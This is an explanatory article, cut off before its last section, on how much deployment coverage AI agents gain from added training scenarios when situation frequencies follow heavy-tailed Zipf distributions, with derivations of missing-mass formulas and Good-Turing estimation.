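# Heavy-tailed situations and the diminishing coverage gained from added training scenarios

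## What are training scenarios, coverage and heavy-tailed situations?

A training scenario is a case that a developer builds or selects for an AI system to practise on. For a self-driving car, it might be a stopped school bus. For an AI agent, a model that carries out work in software with little supervision, it might be an invoice with a missing order number. Once the system is in real use, or deployment, the developer does not choose how often each situation occurs. Some come up every hour and some once in several years.

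Developers pay for scenarios roughly one by one, so a developer who already has ten thousand will want to know what the next thousand will add. The answer would be simple if all situations were equally common. But when a few kinds of situation are common and a great many are rare, the early scenarios cover a large part of the work and each later batch covers less, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution.

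### Environments, tasks and their price

For an agent, a training scenario is a task. AI laboratories train agents on tasks by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a verifier (a scoring program or a rubric) scores the attempt, and training makes the strategies that scored well more likely. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, formally treats a verifier as a function from the prompt and the model's output to a number between 0 and 1. The model acts in an environment, which is simulated software. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment that imitates Excel, where one task is to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region. The environment supplies a working spreadsheet, and the verifier compares the model's table with a reference solution. A spreadsheet environment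 can hold hundreds of tasks, so there may be far more tasks than environments.

Specialist start-ups build many of these environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of them, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. One of them, Bespoke Labs, has since raised $40 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now build environments too. The largest sums involve Mercor, which supplies experts to train and evaluate models. Investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026. By then it had bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. The laboratories also have their own teams.

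Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so a thousand more tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. The environment costs extra, about $20,000 for a replica of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complicated as Slack.

Laboratories need many tasks partly because no ready-made stock exists. A language model first learns from internet text, but developers must build most reinforcement-learning tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel point out. Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. The model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks in training a single model,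 V3.2. But near-copies of a task the model can already do add very little. Buyers therefore want variety as well as volume, and Lee argues that new kinds of environment widen an agent's abilities in ways that more data of the same kind cannot. How the tasks relate to what the system will meet in deployment is thus a better guide to what a developer has bought than the number of tasks.

### Situation types and coverage

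A situation type is a class of cases that the developer treats as one kind. Its frequency is its share of all cases in deployment, and its rank is its position when types are listed from most to least common. Suppose an agent processes a firm's incoming invoices, and every hundred invoices divide into ten types as follows (the figures are invented).

| Rank | Situation type | Cases per 100 | Coverage down to this rank | Uncovered share |
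|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice matches the order | 34 | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | Price differs from the order | 17 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | Quantity differs from the order | 11 | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | Order number missing | 9 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | Duplicate invoice | 7 | 78% | 22% |
| 6 | Supplier not yet in the system | 6 | 84% | 16% |
| 7 | Wrong tax rate | 5 | 89% | 11% |
| 8 | Foreign currency | 4 | 93% | 7% |
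| 9 | Credit note to set against an earlier invoice | 4 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | Supplier's bank details have changed | 3 | 100% | 0% |

Coverage is the probability that the next situation in deployment belongs to a type for which the developer has prepared the system. If the developer builds scenarios for the top five types, coverage is 34 + 17 + 11 + 9 + 7 = 78%. The uncovered share is what remains, here 22%; statisticians call it the missing mass. In symbols, if *p*ₖ is the frequency of the type at rank *k*, and the developer prepares the system for the *K* most common types, then

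coverage = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ₌*K*, and uncovered share = 1 − coverage.

The most common half of the types make up nearly four fifths of the cases. The first scenario type adds 34 percentage points of coverage and the tenth adds 3, though the tenth may take as much work to build, or more, since fewer people have dealt with it.

The weights come from deployment, so the same scenarios can give different coverage in different places. At a firm that buys mostly from abroad, foreign currency might rank second, and an agent without scenarios for it would be much less prepared there. Coverage also differs from the success rate. An agent that correctly handles nine in ten cases of the five types it has trained on, and no others, gets about 70 of the 100 invoices right.

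### Zipf's law

The invoice figures follow a rule best known from the study of words. In ordinary English a few words such as "the" and "a" supply most of the running text, while "catamaran" and "ravioli" hardly ever occur. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, reviews the regularity behind this, which bears the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf: the frequency of the word at rank *k* is roughly proportional to 1/*k*ˢ, with the exponent *s* close to 1. With *s* = 1 the second word is half as frequent as the first and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. For a list of *N* types the shares must add up to one, which gives

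*p*ₖ = (1/*k*ˢ) ÷ (1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/*N*ˢ).

Put *N* = 10 and *s* = 1 into this formula, round to whole percentages, and the invoice table comes out.

The exponent sets how quickly frequency falls with rank. At *s* = 2, the tenth type is a hundredth as common as the first, while at *s* = 0.5, the hundredth type is still a tenth as common as the first. At *s* = 0, all types are equally frequent. Piantadosi remarks that someone who had never seen word counts might reasonably expect words to be equally frequent. The exponent's effect on coverage is easier to see with a list of 1,000 types.

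| Exponent *s* | Share of the most common type | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 100 | Share of the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal frequency) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8.1% | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 39.1% | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 94.3% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Here, a distribution has a heavy tail when rare types are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of all cases. The row for *s* = 2 has hundreds of rare types but essentially no heavy tail, so a developer can prepare for ten types and leave the rest to a human. At *s* = 1, the top hundred types cover more than two thirds of cases, but the remaining 900 still account for nearly a third, and each adds on average about a twentieth of what a type in the top hundred added. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The equal-frequency row is the extreme case. Every type there adds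 the same coverage, so returns do not diminish, but preparing for the first few types also covers only a small share of cases.

The length of the list matters too. When *s* is 1 or less, the sum in the formula grows without limit as types are added, so the rule can only describe a list that ends somewhere, and one has to say where. (How fast coverage rises along the list is the subject of the next section.)

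Such a rule is rough even for words. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to 31,075 texts from the Project Gutenberg library. The most successful version passed a standard statistical test on about 40% of the texts, and the next best on 15%. The exponent can also change along the list. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* shows that frequencies fall more steeply among very rare words, with an exponent above two. If situations behaved like these words, a developer who measured *s* on common situations and then extended the line would overestimate how often very rare situations occur.

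Piantadosi also describes how measuring word frequencies can mislead. Even if all words were equally likely, some would appear more often than others in a finite sample by chance, and ranking them by those same counts would produce a falling curve that could be mistaken for a real pattern. His remedy is to split the sample in two, then take the ranks from one half and the frequencies from the other. The same caution applies to a firm's log of invoices, especially a short one. The figures for English also don't show how often particular invoices or traffic situations occur, so those frequencies must be measured separately.

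### Rare types and large losses

"Heavy tail" can also describe quantities whose largest values are far above the typical one. Many quantities cluster around a typical size. According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest and shortest adult men on record differ in height by a factor of only 4.8, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. The sizes of earthquakes and wars are similarly skewed. In this sense, the tail consists of very large events. In the earlier sense, which applies to words and invoices, it consists of a very large number of kinds, none of which need be large or harmful. A firm may lose much of its clerks' time to hundreds of odd invoices without ever suffering a disaster, and a single familiar type of event can have a heavy tail of losses.

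In driving the two occur together, which may be why writers often move from one to the other. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the "long-tail challenge" as the need to handle seemingly endless low-probability situations. The engineer Philip Koopman had already warned, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working. Both claims are about the number of rare types. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman makes a separate point about severity, which is that risk matters more than frequency in systems on which lives depend. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, because the jackpot is the outcome people care about but a record of a million tickets will probably not contain one.

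Coverage as defined above gives every case the same weight, regardless of severity. A developer can account for severity by multiplying each uncovered type's frequency by the average loss when the agent mishandles it, then adding up the results. Suppose a mishandled price difference costs the firm $50, and a payment to a fraudster's new bank account costs $20,000. Per hundred invoices, an agent unprepared for the second-ranked type then costs the firm at most 17 × $50 = $850, and one unprepared for the tenth-ranked type costs it up to 3 × $20,000 = $60,000. A developer who wanted to reduce financial losses would therefore start at the bottom of the table.

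The phrase "edge case" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a situation that is rare in deployment or one that is under-represented in training, and Koopman prefers the second meaning for safety work. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data left out rain and construction zones. Raincoats are common, so this was an edge case only in the second sense. Riley quotes Mercor's co-chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, as saying that models with good benchmark scores can still fail on the edge cases "that define how a specific business runs". Some of those cases are presumably common within the business.

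### Two assumptions behind the counting

Adding up frequencies, as in the invoice table, works only if each case belongs to exactly one type and cases of the same type are similar enough that preparing for some of them prepares for all. Real cases don't always meet these conditions. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the maintainers of OpenEnv, a toolkit for building environments, discuss a scheduling environment called Calendar Gym. Agents succeeded on roughly 90% of tasks that named the calendar by its explicit identifier, but on only roughly 40% of the same tasks when the calendar was described in natural language. A developer who had listed "schedule a meeting" as one type would have been treating two types as one.

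Combinations of familiar features make the difficulty worse. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. Any decent set of training data will include pedestrians, poles and signs, but it may not include this combination. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations, so the length of the list depends heavily on how finely one divides scenes.

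Using broader categories does not necessarily remove the heavy tail, at least for words. In *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) counted the words in long literary texts in four languages, once by word form and once by dictionary entry, which combines "walk" and "walked" into one item. Both counts followed a power law over several orders of magnitude.

The other assumption is that a system learns each type only from its own examples. If so, practice with price differences doesn't help with quantity differences, and the developer must supply examples for every row of the table. Few people who build environments seem to believe this. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble each other and "leverage common skills", which makes sense only if practice on one task helps with another, an effect called transfer.

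Later sections test both assumptions, which can lead to errors in opposite directions. The developer's count overstates coverage if one type on the list is really several, but if skills transfer, it understates how much of the uncovered share the system can already handle.

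## How fast does coverage grow as scenarios are added?

A developer can add scenarios by drawing cases at random, such as invoices from last year's files, and turning each into a training task, or by ranking situation types by frequency and building scenarios for the most common first. Random drawing produces many repeats, while building in order requires knowing the frequencies beforehand. The mathematics of the two methods is closely related, and random drawing is easier to start with because it assumes less.

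### Drawing cases at random

Suppose the developer draws *n* cases independently from deployment, and a single example of a type is enough to prepare the system for it. One draw misses the type at rank *k* with probability 1 − *p*ₖ, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ. The next case in deployment is of that type with probability *p*ₖ. The product of the two is the probability that the next case is of type *k* and that type *k* is still missing from the training set. Adding up over all types gives the expected uncovered share:

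*U*(*n*) = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ.

For the ten invoice types in the previous section, ten random invoices leave 27% of cases uncovered, twenty leave 13%, and forty leave 4%. Ten scenarios, one built for each type, would cover every case. Ten random invoices do worse because three or four of them will usually be plain invoices that match their orders.

The same sum appears wherever people sample from a long list. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, mention "fish in a pond or words in a language corpus". In machine learning it comes from Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, who studied the simplest learner he could think of. It memorises the right answer for every item it has met and fails on all others, so its error rate is exactly the uncovered share. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, starts from a general model of how people,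 firms and machines gain experience. He defines the level of learning as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation, which is the same quantity as coverage.

Neither model allows for transfer. Novikov states this, and Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the observed curves. The results below therefore apply to a system that learns each type only from examples of that type.

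### Equal frequencies

If all *K* types are equally common, every *p*ₖ is 1/*K* and the sum reduces to

*U*(*n*) = (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n*/*K*).

In this case, the uncovered share falls exponentially, as in radioactive decay. Each draw removes the same fraction of the remaining uncovered cases, so halving them always takes the same number of draws, about 0.69*K*. With 1,000 types, 693 draws leave half the cases uncovered, another 693 leave a quarter, and about 4,600 in all leave 1%.

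If the ten invoice types were equally common, ten draws would leave 35% uncovered, compared with 27% for the actual uneven distribution. After twenty draws the two are nearly level, at 12% and 13%. After forty, the equal distribution leaves 1.5% uncovered and the uneven one still leaves more than 4%. Coverage of an uneven distribution grows quickly at first, because the common types turn up early, and then slows as mostly rare types remain.

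For any finite list, there is a limit to how slow that finish can be. A type with frequency *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected uncovered share after *n* draws. This contribution peaks when *p* is about 1/*n*, and even then it is below 1/*n*. A list of *K* types can therefore leave at most *K*/*n* uncovered on average, whatever the frequencies. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) proves this bound and cites Berend and Kontorovich for the result that it can be improved only by a constant factor. With 1,000 types, 100,000 draws are always enough to reduce the expected uncovered share to 1%. The bound is useless when there are more types than draws.

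### A Zipf tail with *s* above 1

Now let *p*ₖ = *c*/*k*ˢ with *s* greater than 1, where *c* is the constant that makes the shares add up to one (about 0.61 when *s* = 2). The list can then be infinite, and the bound in the last paragraph doesn't help. Novikov's proof replaces the sum with an integral, in three steps.

1. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−*np*). The uncovered share is then roughly the integral of *cx*^(−*s*) e^(−*ncx*^(−*s*)) over all ranks *x* from 1 upwards.
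2. Write *u* for *ncx*^(−*s*), the number of times one would expect the type at rank *x* to have turned up in *n* draws, and integrate over *u* instead of *x*.
3. Everything that depends on *n* now comes out in front of the integral, and what stays behind is a fixed number, Γ(1 − 1/*s*), a value of the gamma function.

The result is

*U*(*n*) ≈ *A* × *n*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*), with *A* = *c*^(1/*s*) Γ(1 − 1/*s*)/*s*.

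*A* is 0.69 for *s* = 2, 0.94 for *s* = 1.5 and 1.12 for *s* = 1.1. Hutter had found the same exponent in 2021. He writes the Zipf exponent as α + 1 and Novikov writes it as 1 + β, so their α/(1 + α) and β/(1 + β) are both (*s* − 1)/*s* here. Hutter also simulated the process for *s* = 2 and *s* = 1.1, and the exponents he fitted were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091.

This is a power law rather than exponential decay. At *s* = 2, the uncovered share falls with the square root of the number of draws, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many draws. Ten thousand draws leave 0.7% uncovered at *s* = 2 and 48% at *s* = 1.1.

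The formula gives the average uncovered share over all the samples a developer might draw. In practice, it also approximates the uncovered share of a single large sample. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, show that for tails of this kind, the ratio of a single sample's uncovered share to the formula's value approaches 1 as the sample grows.

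### Building types in order of frequency

A developer who knows the ranking can skip the repeats. After building for the *m* most common types, the uncovered share is what remains of the list beyond rank *m*:

*U* = Σ *c*/*k*ˢ over all *k* > *m* ≈ *c*/(*s* − 1) × *m*^(−(*s*−1)).

The exponent is now *s* − 1, which is larger than (*s* − 1)/*s*, so coverage grows faster per scenario. The two results describe the same process, though. After *n* draws, a type has probably turned up if its expected count *np*ₖ is above 1, and probably not if it is well below 1. The boundary is where *nc*/*k*ˢ = 1, at rank *k* = (*cn*)^(1/*s*). Random drawing therefore reaches down the list to a rank of the order of *n*^(1/*s*), and substituting *n*^(1/*s*) for *m* in *m*^(−(*s*−1)) gives back *n*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*).

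Gnedin and colleagues show that the number of distinct types in *n* draws approaches Γ(1 − 1/*s*) × (*cn*)^(1/*s*). Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law, which says that a text's vocabulary grows more slowly than its length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives it from Zipf's law under broad conditions. At *s* = 2, ten thousand draws yield about 138 distinct types, and the rest are repeats. By chance, the draws include a few rare types and miss some more common ones, so they leave 0.69% uncovered, compared with 0.44% for the 138 most common types. The ratio between these two figures approaches a constant as the number of draws grows, so the exponent is unaffected.

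It is generous to assume that one example is enough to learn a type. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a neural network learns separate units of skill, each of which needs some threshold number of examples, τ. The last unit learned is then the one that about τ of the examples require, and its rank is proportional to (*n*/τ)^(1/*s*). If each type takes fifty examples instead of one, the developer needs roughly fifty times as many draws for the same coverage, but the exponent remains (*s* − 1)/*s*.

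Michaud and colleagues tested this theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law with *s* = 1.4. Small networks trained on between 10,000 and 5 million examples learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one fairly suddenly, and the average error fell along the smooth power law that the theory predicts. The experiment shows that real networks can follow the formula when the subtasks are designed, as these were, to have nothing in common.

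### The cost of halving the uncovered share

To halve *m*^(−(*s*−1)), one must multiply *m* by 2^(1/(*s*−1)). To halve *n*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*), one must multiply *n* by 2^(*s*/(*s*−1)).

| Exponent *s* | Types needed to halve the uncovered share | Draws needed to halve it | Uncovered after the top 1,000 types | Uncovered after 1,000 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as many | 4 times as many | 0.06% | 2.2% |
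| 1.5 | 4 times as many | 8 times as many | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times as many | 2,048 times as many | 47% | 60% |

The multiplier for draws is always twice the multiplier for types. If a share *U* of cases is still uncovered, the developer must look through 1/*U* cases on average to find the next new type, so halving *U* doubles the number of cases to search for each one. The extra draws matter less when reading a log is easy and building a task is hard, because the developer can draw at random, discard the repeats and spend effort mainly on new types.

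Between *s* = 1.5 and *s* = 1.1 the price changes out of all proportion to the exponent. Suppose the developer builds one task per type, at the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported. At *s* = 1.5, going from 1,000 types to 4,000 costs between $600,000 and $6 million and brings the uncovered share from 2.4% to 1.2%. At *s* = 1.1, the halving from 47% to 24% takes more than a million further types and costs at least $200 million. A developer who is unsure whether *s* is 1.1 or 1.5 therefore hardly knows what coverage will cost. (Estimating *s* from data is a problem for the next section.)

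If each scenario covers a new type, in order of frequency, adding a thousand scenarios to an existing ten thousand raises coverage by 0.0006 percentage points at *s* = 2, 0.04 points at *s* = 1.5 and 0.36 points at *s* = 1.1. The gain is larger with a heavier tail because more cases remain uncovered. The first ten thousand types leave out 38% of all cases at *s* = 1.1 but almost none at *s* = 2. A small gain from new scenarios can therefore mean that coverage is nearly complete, or that a large share of cases remains, spread across many rare types. To tell which, a developer has to compare the gain with the uncovered share.

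### Exponents of 1 and below

When *s* is 1, the list must stop at some number of types *N*. The first *m* terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to about ln *m* + 0.58, so coverage is roughly (ln *m* + 0.58)/(ln *N* + 0.58). Coverage therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of types built. The table shows coverage for a million types, with *s* = 0.5 for comparison.

| Types built, in order | Coverage at *s* = 1 | Coverage at *s* = 0.5 |
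|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

At *s* = 1, each tenfold increase in types adds 16 points of coverage. At $200 per type, the first 52 points cost $200,000 and the last 16 cost $180 million. Halving the uncovered share means going from *m* types to the geometric mean of *m* and *N*, so a developer with 1,000 types needs about 32,000, and one with 100,000 needs about 316,000. The multiplier is no longer fixed but shrinks as the developer nears the end of the list, although the number of new types needed rises until the developer has built a quarter of the list.

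Random draws follow the same pattern for a while. Ten thousand draws leave 47% uncovered, a hundred thousand leave 31% and a million leave 15%. Ten million leave only 2.6%, because even the rarest type has had a fair chance of appearing by then. After that, the decline is exponential. Hutter saw the start of this faster decline in real text. He took the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occurred only once, and computed the learning curve for a learner that has to classify each word. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at first, but with more data the error fell faster than the fitted line because the list of words was finite.

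At *s* = 1, coverage also depends on the total number of types, which nobody knows exactly. The top 1,000 types cover 52% of cases if there are a million types and 35% if there are a billion. The total depends on how finely one divides situations, as the stop-sign example in the previous section showed. It hardly matters when *s* is well above 1, because the rarest types then make up such a small share of cases.

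When *s* is below 1, coverage is roughly (*m*/*N*)^(1−*s*). It therefore depends on the fraction of the list that the developer has built, and a list twice as long takes twice as much work for the same coverage. At *s* = 0.5, half coverage requires a quarter of all types and 90% coverage requires 81% of them. Returns diminish slowly, since even the rarest type is half as common as the average one, but coverage starts low, with a thousand scenarios covering only 3% of cases. Drawing scenarios at random gives almost the same coverage as it would if all types were equally common. After as many draws as there are types, 33% of cases remain uncovered, compared with 37% under equal frequencies.

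The theory of training time has a similar division at *s* = 1. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) covers a very simple language model that learns from Zipf-distributed words by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing error. The number of steps needed is a power of the desired accuracy when the exponent is above 1, but depends on the size of the vocabulary when the exponent is 1 or below.

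### A tail heavier than any power law with *s* above 1

An endless list can have a heavier tail than *s* = 1.1, or even *s* = 1.001, and still have frequencies that add up to one. One example is *p*ₖ proportional to 1/(*k*(ln *k*)²), starting from *k* = 2. The frequencies beyond rank *m* add up to roughly a constant divided by ln *m*, so halving the uncovered share requires doubling ln *m*, which means squaring *m*. A developer who has covered the thousand most common types would need to cover a million to halve the uncovered share, and a trillion to halve it again.

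The most common type on this list makes up about half of all cases, and the first thousand types leave only 7% uncovered, compared with 47% for the list with *s* = 1.1. Halving the uncovered share from there takes about a thousand times as many types on either list. After a million types, the next halving still takes a thousand times as many for the list with *s* = 1.1, but a million times as many for this one. High early coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical number of additional types will cover the remaining cases.

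Random drawing does no better here, because the number of draws must also be squared. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) discusses a theorem of Samuel Karlin which implies that, in a large sample from such a list, almost every type that appears at all appears exactly once. A developer looking through a log of such samples would find a few situations that recur often and a great many that occur only once.

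### Power-law curves without a heavy tail

Novikov warns that quite different mechanisms can produce the same power-law curve when an AI system's error is plotted against the amount of training data. Setting the curve's exponent equal to (*s* − 1)/*s* therefore does not establish that the system faces a heavy tail with that value of *s*.

Even the coverage model can yield a power law without a heavy tail. Suppose each type is half as common as the one before, so that ten types cover 99.9% of cases. A developer who builds them in order halves the uncovered share with each type. But Hutter shows that under random drawing the error falls roughly as 1/*n*, which is a power law. Its exponent of 1 would distinguish this case from a heavy tail, where the exponent (*s* − 1)/*s* is always below 1.

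Novikov's main alternative involves no rare situations. A system trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, and its error is the sum of many components that decay exponentially, each shrinking by its own constant fraction per step. The fast components soon vanish and the slow ones remain, so the total error falls more and more slowly. If the decay rates follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a longer right side), the total is exactly a power law. A group of learners who differ in speed produces the same average curve. According to Novikov, the curves differ visibly only over very long stretches of training, and using measurements to tell the mechanisms apart is "practically impossible".

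He concludes that a learning curve reveals little about the learner's inner structure. By the same reasoning, it reveals little about the environment, which is hard to reconcile with his paper's main thesis that the curve's shape reflects the environment first and the learner second. The thesis may be correct about causes, but it doesn't allow anyone to infer the distribution of situations from a curve.

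An experiment supports the warning. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, to predict the next step of a random walk on a network of about 8,000 randomly connected points. All points came up about equally often, and the data contained no power law. The error still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75, and a power law fitted far better than an exponential. Putting 0.75 into the coverage formula would wrongly imply a Zipf tail with *s* of about 4.

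Part of the explanation is that the next step of a random walk is random, so the model can't memorise it and must estimate probabilities, which improve only gradually. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that even plain counting would give an excess error inversely proportional to the amount of data. Hutter likewise found that some noise in the correct answers turns the exponential curve of a finite list into a power law. The training process may also contribute. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) traces a power law to the softmax, the function that converts a network's scores into probabilities. When nearly all the probability belongs on one answer, the signal that drives learning fades as a power law, whatever the data look like.

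The link to Zipf's law has received most attention for language models, but there the predicted and measured exponents do not match well. Dębowski uses an estimate from text equivalent to *s* = 1.25, which predicts that error falls as the amount of data to the power −0.2. The best-known measurement, by Kaplan and colleagues, gives an exponent of about −0.095. Halving the error would take 32 times as much data at the predicted exponent and nearly 1,500 times as much at the measured one. Dębowski points out that the two estimates come from collections of text of very different sizes and that measured exponents vary hugely between studies, so he doubts that a theoretical derivation can account for all of them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes an explanation based instead on two statistical properties of language, and lists several rival proposals.

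The inference is weaker still for agents, since they learn by reinforcement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a study of game-playing systems, notes that no complete theory explained scaling laws in any reinforcement-learning setting. If an agent's failure rate falls as a power of the number of training tasks, the agent may be learning to handle a long tail of rare situations, or it may be slowly improving at a moderate number of common ones, and one has to count the situations to find out which.

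## How can anyone tell how much remains unseen?

The formulas in the previous section require the frequencies of all situation types, which no developer knows. A developer can usually get a log, such as last year's invoices, and count how often each type occurs in it. If each type's share of the log is used as its frequency, every type that has not yet occurred gets a frequency of zero, so the estimated uncovered share is always zero. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, trace a better estimate to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

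### Types that occur exactly once

The Good-Turing estimate is

uncovered share ≈ number of types that occur exactly once ÷ number of cases in the log.

Suppose a log of 1,000 invoices contains 141 types (the figures are again invented). Of these, 94 occur once, 16 twice, 7 three times and 24 more often. The estimate is 94 ÷ 1,000, or 9.4%. Even if the developer builds scenarios for all 141 types, about one future invoice in eleven will be of a type that no scenario covers.

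This works because any invoice in the log can be treated as the next to arrive after the other 999. Its type is new only if none of those 999 shares it, which means the type occurs exactly once in the log. This is true of 94 of the 1,000 invoices, so the "next" one is new 94 times in 1,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives this interpretation and the algebra behind it. A type with frequency *p* occurs exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the previous section's formula for the expected uncovered share after *n* − 1 draws. The developer can estimate this share without knowing the frequencies or the total number of types.

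*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to systems that need a minimum number of examples of each type. By similar algebra, the types seen once in the log make up about 2 × 16 ÷ 1,000 = 3.2% of future invoices, and those seen twice about 3 × 7 ÷ 1,000 = 2.1%. So for an agent that needs three examples, the uncovered share is 9.4 + 3.2 + 2.1 = 14.7%.

All this assumes that the cases are independent draws from deployment. Ben-Hamou and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic for words, since each word depends on those before it. Invoices may not be independent either, because they can come in bursts. If one supplier's faulty software produces twenty strange invoices in a week, their type looks common even though all twenty came from a single fault. Bursts like this make the estimate too low.

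### How far to trust the estimate

In absolute terms, the error is small for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*, so the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.8 points for 10,000. Chance also has little effect on the uncovered share of a long log. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a theorem that the uncovered share of a single log exceeds the average for logs of its size by more than *ε* with probability at most e^(−*ε*²*n*). For 10,000 cases and an excess of 3 points, that bound is about 1 in 8,000.

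A developer who wants a guarantee has to accept a wider margin. Favaro and Naulet derive a confidence interval that requires no assumption about the distribution, though they describe its constants as slightly pessimistic. For the log of 1,000 invoices, their formula gives an upper limit of about 37% at 95% confidence. A log of 100,000 from the same distribution would give an estimate of 2.0% and an upper limit of 2.8%.

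An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters if 40% of cases are uncovered, but it is too large to distinguish an uncovered share of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Statisticians therefore also study the relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the true value. The shape of the tail determines how this error behaves. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) considers "regularly varying" tails, which are power laws and slight modifications of them, such as a power law multiplied by a logarithm. For these tails, the Good-Turing estimate is consistent, meaning that its relative error goes to zero as the log grows. For a Zipf tail the error shrinks like *n*^(−1/(2*s*)), and the paper proves that no other estimator can improve on that rate. A log a hundred times as long reduces the relative error by a factor of about 3 at *s* = 2 and about 8 at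 *s* = 1.1.

A heavier tail makes it easier to estimate how much remains unseen, because the number of types seen only once keeps growing with the log, and large counts vary little relative to their size. In the invoice example, that number rises from 94 in 1,000 cases to about 2,000 in 100,000. If each type is instead half as common as the one before, a log of any length contains on average only 1.4 types seen once, so the estimate jumps between 0, 1/*n* and 2/*n* by chance.

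Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can remove this difficulty for every distribution. They take the halving list and split each type beyond the first into two parts, one with a quarter of the frequency and one with three quarters. Two firms could then have lists that differ only in which part of a particular pair is larger. With a small but fixed probability, both firms record the same log, in which only one part of that pair has occurred. The missing part is the larger one at only one of the firms, so their uncovered shares differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. Any estimator must give both firms the same answer because it uses only the log. A developer who knows the general form of the distribution can do better, but that knowledge has to come from outside the log.

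Even for regularly varying tails, the guarantee holds only once the sample is large enough, and Favaro and Naulet show that no single sample size is enough for all such distributions. They obtain a uniform guarantee only under a stricter condition on how closely the tail follows a power law.

### Types far rarer than one in *n*

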